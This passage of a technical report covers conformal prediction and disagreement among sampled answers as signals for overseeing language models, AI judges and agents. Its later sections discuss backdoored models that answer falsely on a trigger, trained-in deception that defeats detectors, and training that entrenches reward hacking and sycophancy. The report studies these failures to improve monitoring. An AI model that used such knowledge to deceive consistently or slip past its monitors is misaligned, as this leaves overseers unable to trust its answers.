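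Conditional coverage would require 90% coverage for every possible input. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites a known result that, without assumptions about the data, only the set of all possible answers can guarantee this. In imaging, for example, no two measurements are identical, so the calibration set contains no case exactly like the new one. Unless we assume that similar measurements have similar errors, we cannot infer the error in the new case from the calibration cases.

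Conformal prediction can guarantee average coverage for known groups. If the hard cases all come from an older scanner, a hospital can calibrate that scanner separately and get 90% average coverage for its patients. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases per group, because with eight the threshold would have to be the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats split conformal prediction, which fits a single constant as the threshold, as the simplest case of a more general method. Letting the threshold depend on chosen features of a case extends the guarantee to groups defined by those features, but someone still has to know which features matter.

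### Answers that never appear in the samples

An interval can contain values that no sample had, but a set built from a language model's sampled answers can contain only those answers. If a model answers "Sydney" in all ten runs when asked for the capital of Australia, no threshold can put "Canberra" in the set.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. They define the missing mass as the probability that the true answer $Y$ is not among the $t$ answers sampled so far:

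$$\theta(x,t) = \Pr\big(Y \notin \{y_1, \dots, y_t\} \mid x\big)$$

Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next answer has a meaning not yet sampled. They use the Good–Turing formula, which also underlies the correction by McCabe and colleagues. The estimate is the share of answers whose meaning appears only once, so it is 20% for ten answers in clusters of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Noorani and colleagues also estimate how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, as $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of meanings that appear exactly twice and $t$ is the number of answers sampled so far. In this example, the expected reduction is 4 percentage points. Their method keeps sampling while the expected reduction is large enough, so it uses more of its budget on questions where new answers are still likely.

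Their prediction sets may include the label "everything else", for all the answers the model has not given. A set with this label always counts as covering the truth but tells the reader little, so the method makes the label a last resort. An answer with estimated probability $p$ scores $1-p$, while "everything else" scores $2-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the estimated missing mass. Split conformal prediction then sets the threshold as usual. If ten answers all differ in meaning, $\theta$ is 1 and the label scores 1, so a lower threshold is enough to include it. If all ten agree, the label scores 2, the highest possible score.

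Noorani and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B to compare their method, CPQ, with two earlier methods on reasoning questions. The earlier methods had no "everything else" label, so they added one, and they gave all three methods the same average number of samples.

| Questions | Target | CPQ coverage | Sets with "everything else": CPQ | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 61% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
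| School mathematics | 95% | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

In mathematics, at least 79% of the sets contained the right answer explicitly, since 95% were covered and only 16% used the label.

The theory assumes that the model's distribution of answers matches the true one. The coverage guarantee holds without that assumption, but the sets may be less useful. The Good–Turing formula estimates how much probability the model gives to answers it has not yet produced, and that probability can be zero even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a unanimous wrong answer to 12% of questions and the coverage target is 90%. Those questions all have a score of 2 in the calibration data, so the threshold rises to 2 and every set includes "everything else". If the model does this on only 8% of questions, the method can meet its target without including the correct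 answer to any of those questions.

### The matchability ceiling

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) measures how often the right answer is missing from a model's samples. A question is matchable if at least one sampled answer has the same meaning as the reference answer. The coverage of any set built from the samples cannot exceed the share of matchable questions.

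Azizi sampled 50 answers per question, ten for each of five clarified or reworded versions, and grouped them by meaning. The basic score is the combined share of all groups larger than the one with the right answer. If the groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, the score is 0 when the largest group is right, 0.6 when the second is and 0.9 when the third is. If no sampled answer is right, the score is 1. When this happens for more than a tenth of the questions, the threshold for 90% coverage rises to its maximum. The prediction sets then contain every sampled answer but still include the right one for less than 90% of the questions.

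The table gives the measured coverage for a target of 90%.

| Question set | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

Only two of the 18 combinations reached the target. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled the ceiling, so a better threshold or score could not have raised it. On SimpleQA, the sets for Qwen3 8B contained fewer than two answers on average, although each came from 50 samples. A reader who took such a small set as a sign of confidence would usually have been misled.

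A larger model helped only a little. The share of all questions with a matching answer rose from 61% for Qwen3 8B to 66% for Qwen3 32B.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) express the same limit as a lowest achievable error rate, which they estimate from the calibration questions for which no sampled answer is acceptable. If there are 30 such questions among 99, the lowest rate is about 30%, and a user who asks for 90% coverage should be told that it is impossible. In tests on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, coverage usually fell short of targets beyond this limit and was otherwise close to or above the target. Drawing more samples lowered the limit, but each additional sample helped less. A stricter rule for what counts as a match raised the limit, so it depends partly on how the tester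 compares answers.

One response is to give guarantees only for questions that the model can probably answer. Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear, and calibrated on the questions it selected. If a share $\rho$ of the selected questions still lack the right answer, the coverage among them satisfies

$$1 - \alpha - \rho \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1 - \rho$$

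With $\rho = 0.2$ and a 90% target, that is between 70% and 80%. In the experiments with this classifier, coverage averaged 74% on the selected questions, which was better than the 65% overall but still well below the 90% target.

Azizi also tested detectors that look at the samples and warn when the right answer is missing. A trained detector had an AUROC of 0.78 and warned on 46% of questions. The right answer was missing in 57% of those cases. The Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of only 0.55 and led to warnings on 88% of questions. CPQ's calibration rule warned on 85%, far more often than in the tests by Noorani and colleagues. This is probably because most of Azizi's questions ask for facts, and a model that doesn't know a fact may repeat one wrong answer, producing few new meanings.

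### Declining to answer and removing claims

Other conformal methods keep the single answer and control when the system gives it. According to Noorani and colleagues, a system using conformal abstention estimates the risk of a false answer and does not respond when that risk exceeds a calibrated threshold. The risk score can be semantic entropy or any other measure of disagreement.

Consistent errors limit this method too. Suppose 10% of all questions receive a unanimous wrong answer, and the operator allows wrong answers on at most 5%. A threshold on disagreement must either accept all the unanimous answers or reject them all. Accepting them exceeds the 5% limit, and rejecting them means the system answers nothing. A score that also uses other evidence could avoid this problem.

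For long responses, a system can split the text into claims and remove those with poor scores. The score threshold is calibrated so that a chosen share of the edited responses is factual. Li and colleagues point out that what remains can be too vague to help. For example, a biography reduced to "She was a scientist" may be accurate but tells the reader little.

### When users or models change

Every guarantee above requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage may not hold when the distribution shifts. In the example of easy and hard cases, average coverage falls from 90% to 75% if new users bring equal numbers of both, even with the same model and threshold.

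Wen and colleagues measured the effect of a moderate shift by calibrating on images from the centre of the knee and testing on images progressively closer to its edge. For DISTS, coverage stayed well above the 90% target at every position. For PSNR, it fell below the target only in the images nearest the edge, and for another measure, LPIPS, it declined slightly. All of these images were of knees, and Wen and colleagues advise recalibrating before moving to brains, or to a scanner of a different make or strength.

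A change of model can do more damage because it alters the relation between spread and error. In the DPS example, if an update halved the spread of the samples without reducing their errors, the same multiplier of 2.33 would give intervals of $\pm 0.26$, and their coverage would fall from 90% to 59%. Post-training or a lower temperature can narrow a language model's answers in the same way.

An engineer can correct for a model update by collecting new samples from the new model and setting a new threshold. The old calibration questions can be reused if they still resemble what users ask and the new model did not train on them. If the model did train on them, its errors on those questions will be unusually small, and the new threshold will be too low for users' questions.

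## Using sample disagreement to oversee AI systems

A threshold on disagreement is useful only if crossing it triggers an action. The table lists common uses. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or an email program.

| Use | What the system samples | What it compares | What follows if the samples differ |
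|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding an answer | Several answers to one question | Their meanings | The user gets no answer, or a request to clarify |
| Sending a case to a person | Several answers or diagnoses for one case | Their meanings or labels | A reviewer decides the case |
| Checking an AI judge | Several verdicts on the same work | The verdicts | The majority verdict stands, or a person judges |
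| Pausing an agent | Several proposals for the next action | The tools and the inputs to them | The agent waits for a person or a stronger model |

The best response depends on why the samples differ. An expert can help if the model lacks a fact, but only the user can say what an ambiguous question means. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) treats asking a clarifying question as more advanced than declining to answer.

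With an agent, the system has to compare the proposed actions before carrying out any of them. Operators can compare whole runs only if repeating the task has no lasting effects, as in a search or a test environment.

### A review queue

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the operator sends a case to a reviewer whenever the model's samples for it differ. The samples differ for 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, so reviewers see 150 cases, 40% of them wrong. The other 850 answers go straight to users, and 40 of those are wrong. Reviewing 150 random cases would have caught about 15 errors instead of 60.

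The next table shows how the result changes with the error rate if the samples still differ for 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Cases reviewed | Share of reviewed cases that are wrong | Errors passed to users | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 6% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 125 | 24% | 20 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 150 | 40% | 40 | 4.7% |
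| 300 | 250 | 72% | 120 | 16% |

If 10 answers are wrong, 99 of the 105 reviews are false alarms, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may become less careful. If 300 are wrong, reviewers find an error in most of the answers they check, but about one in six unreviewed answers is wrong.

The 60% may also change when the model improves. Suppose an update cuts the errors from 100 to 50 by correcting only errors that varied across samples. Reviewers now see 105 cases, of which 10 are wrong, and the same 40 errors reach users.

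### Answering only when runs agree

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested a rule under which a system runs each question three times and answers only when all three runs agree. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, using tools to search for and read documents, and Mehta calculated the rule's effects from these runs.

| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
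|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

For three of the models, the rule raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, far more than a majority vote did. But it also withheld many right answers. Under the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would answer 618 out of 1,000 questions, getting about 543 right and 75 wrong. A majority vote would get 822 right, so the rule would withhold about 280 right answers.

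Consistent errors limited the gain. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, a model took at most two different paths in ten runs and its majority answer was wrong. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but 25% of Llama's. Question difficulty also explained some of the link between agreement and accuracy. When Mehta adjusted for it, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which had few errors left to predict.

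Mehta considers it an advantage that the rule matched a conformal threshold without a calibration set. However, the same rule gave 88% accuracy for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and an operator could have discovered this difference only by checking the models' answers against known ones.

### Signals from a single answer

Three runs cost about three times as much as one, so it matters whether a single answer contains a good enough signal. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, March 2026) tested token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token as it writes one answer, not how much its answers vary between runs.

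The test set had 200 questions. Half had known answers, including some odd but true facts. The other half had no known answers because they asked about invented people, events or citations, or about things nobody could know. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters responded to all the questions, and declining to answer counted as correct for the second half. A system then chose 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers to check and replaced any fabrication it found with a refusal. The row for random choice below is a calculation that assumes each check corrects any error in the answer.

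| How the system chose answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Without any checks, accuracy was 75.8%. Entropy did 2.5 to 3.9 points better than length, and its AUROC was 0.757. The comparison may favour entropy a little, because Mason and Anand balanced the lengths of right and wrong answers within each type of question.

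The signal failed on citations. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones because a model can write a plausible fake reference fluently. Entropy also can't separate an honest "I don't know" from a confident correct answer, since both have low entropy. Mason and Anand expect the signal to weaken as models learn to refuse more often.

They also prove that a supervisor who sees only text cannot always tell a true answer from a plausible invention. Their example is a question about a study by a Dr Yamamoto. A model without access to outside information responds in the same way, with the same token probabilities, whether or not the study exists, so entropy cannot distinguish the two cases either. Entropy helped in the experiment because it differed between types of question.

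*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared the two kinds of signal on answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for the entropy of the final layer. Sampling took more computation and was less informative for these answers.

### Asking an AI judge again

Repeating a question to an AI judge shows how much its verdict depends on chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same task. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts, on average, to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and verdicts would probably vary less if the answers differed more in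 quality.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. All ten verdicts agreed on only 40 of the pairs. On the other ten, any two verdicts on the same pair conflicted about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same every time, so this variation matters more for individual cases than for averages.

Split verdicts can also be a sign that the rule is unclear. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge how honestly agents had reported on 774 incomplete pieces of work. The model judged each report eight times, and its verdicts were unanimous in 91% of cases. In 43 of the 69 split cases, the verdicts disagreed about whether the agent had claimed to have checked everything or had only failed to mention a gap. A clearer definition might settle many of these.

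Repeating a judgement cannot correct a bias that affects every verdict. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 72% of Yagubyan's tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for whichever answer comes first, but the paper also describes the order as random, which would rule out that explanation. Swapping the order and comparing the verdicts tests directly for such a preference.

High agreement can also be misleading when one label dominates, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Two judges that each labelled a random 95% of outputs "safe" would agree 90.5% of the time. The paper found that safety judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another.

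Adding different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the standard formula, $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For these ten judges, that is $10/2.89$, or about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

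### Pausing an agent

Some differences between agents' runs are irrelevant to oversight. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), fewer than 5% of agents' written outputs matched word for word, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. A monitor should therefore compare the tools agents use and the inputs they give them, rather than the wording of their outputs. In the same paper, 60% of the divergence between runs began in the first two steps, and ambiguous instructions made the inputs to tools 28% less consistent.

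In Mehta's runs, early divergence was a poor predictor of failure. Agreement on the second action had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for the best measure based on complete runs. One possible reason is that two different searches can lead to the same document. These results suggest that a monitor could not rely on early divergence to decide when to pause an agent before it does any harm.

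Checking every step also increases false alarms. If a monitor wrongly pauses 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 64% of flawless 20-step runs.

How serious an error would be matters as well as how likely it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which isn't. An operator might therefore pause an agent that is about to send an email if its samples disagree even slightly, but let it open files freely.

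Pausing an agent is useful only if it also leads to a better outcome. In *ReDAct* (2026), a larger model takes over a step when the uncertainty of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. Li, Duan and colleagues measured the effects of this and three other kinds of help in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026). They restarted 1,864 runs by two agents from every step before the last, with each kind of help, and ran about 82,000 continuations to the end.

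Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no score reliably found the step where help would work. Help at a random step of a run that would have succeeded lowered the run's score by an average of up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained a monitor on the measured effects of help and limited how often it could disturb successful runs. The monitor raised results by an average of 7.8 points. They used uncertainty scores based on token probabilities and left out sampling because it takes more computation, so the evidence about sample disagreement is indirect. But help triggered by any signal risks disturbing successful runs.

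### Models that mislead consistently

Sample disagreement misses consistent deception, like any other consistent error, because the samples all agree. Suppose training has taught an AI judge to approve any program that contains a certain comment. If the judge evaluates such a program ten times, it will approve it every time, because the comment is always there. A model that deceives strategically could be just as consistent. If something in the prompt leads it to conclude that a false answer serves its goal, it could reach that conclusion in every run, since every run starts from the same prompt.

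*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found in a direct test that deception was less stable than honesty. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a disadvantage, such as losing a raise by giving a colleague credit, and drew five samples per dilemma at temperature 1. If the first sample recommended deception, the others often switched to honesty, while honest recommendations seldom changed.

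Part of this difference could reflect how often the models were honest. If a model recommends honesty 80% of the time on every dilemma, a second sample will reverse 80% of deceptive recommendations and only 20% of honest ones. The models were also advising on other people's dilemmas rather than hiding an aim of their own.

Tests on models trained to give false answers are less encouraging. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. In Qwen3 32B, low stated belief detected deception that nobody had requested, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on two test sets. The researchers also tested models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a female name. In one of these, based on Qwen2.5 72B, stated belief, willingness to defend the answer and token probabilities all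 performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar drop in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors that used internal activity or token probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models (0.5 is chance). A judge that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

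Neither of the last two studies measured disagreement among repeated answers, but they show that a monitor can detect lies that a model is prompted to tell and still fail to detect lies that it learned to tell in training.

### Training against the signal

Training can also remove the disagreement itself. Suppose developers reward a model whenever two of its answers match. If it gives one answer with probability $p$ and a second answer otherwise, its average reward is

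$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.58 when $p$ is 0.7 and rises to 1 when the model always gives the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. After extended training, the reward jumped while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 3B model that learned to answer "0" to science questions. On one question, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, before it gave "0". It received the full reward because all its samples agreed on "0".

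Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models with deliberately instilled faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but generally increased sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer). Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable faults and strengthens stable ones.

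A developer can create similar pressure without training on the disagreement signal. If the developer always releases the version of a model that sends the fewest cases to review, this favors versions that repeat the same error across samples over versions whose errors vary.

### Validating a disagreement signal

An operator who wants to rely on disagreement can test it in five steps:

1. Collect cases from the actual use and establish the right outcome for each one without relying on the model. Results from a public question set may not carry over, because its error rate may differ. Mason and Anand likewise advise recalibrating entropy thresholds for each domain.

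2. Report the results for each subgroup, including how many cases the system answers and how many errors it catches. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in the review-queue example are in a second language. They include 30 of the 100 errors, but the samples differ for only 5 of those 30. The overall detection rate is still 60%, yet it is only 17% in the second language. Mehta warns of a different problem, that a system may mostly decline rare types of question and so hide its failures on them.

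3. Count consistent errors separately by checking a random selection of the cases on which all samples agree. In the review-queue example, 100 of the 850 unreviewed answers would contain about five errors. If 300 checks find no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If deception is a concern, the test should also include models that researchers have trained to mislead.

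4. Repeat the test after every change of model or settings. In a small test by Mehta, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average number of different paths Claude took in five runs from 1.0 to 1.7, but accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7 until Mehta changed the top-p setting, because the service did not fully apply the temperature. An operator could have mistaken this for confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, changed only whether two Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted correct answers with reasoning off and errors with it on.

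5. Compare disagreement with cheaper signals at equal cost and with the same share of questions answered, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does for methods of withholding answers. One cheap option is to ask the model to check its own answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), this reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's error from 37% to 27% on a set of science questions when it answered 80% of them, compared with ranking by average token probability. On TruthfulQA, however, ranking by the total log-probability of the answer did better than self-checking. The budget should include the reviewers' time. Suppose nine extra samples for each of 1,000 answers cost $180 in total and a review costs $5. Without the extra samples, the operator could pay for 36 more reviews. If token entropy finds 50 errors in 150 reviews and disagreement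 finds 60, entropy is the better choice if those 36 reviews find more than ten further errors.
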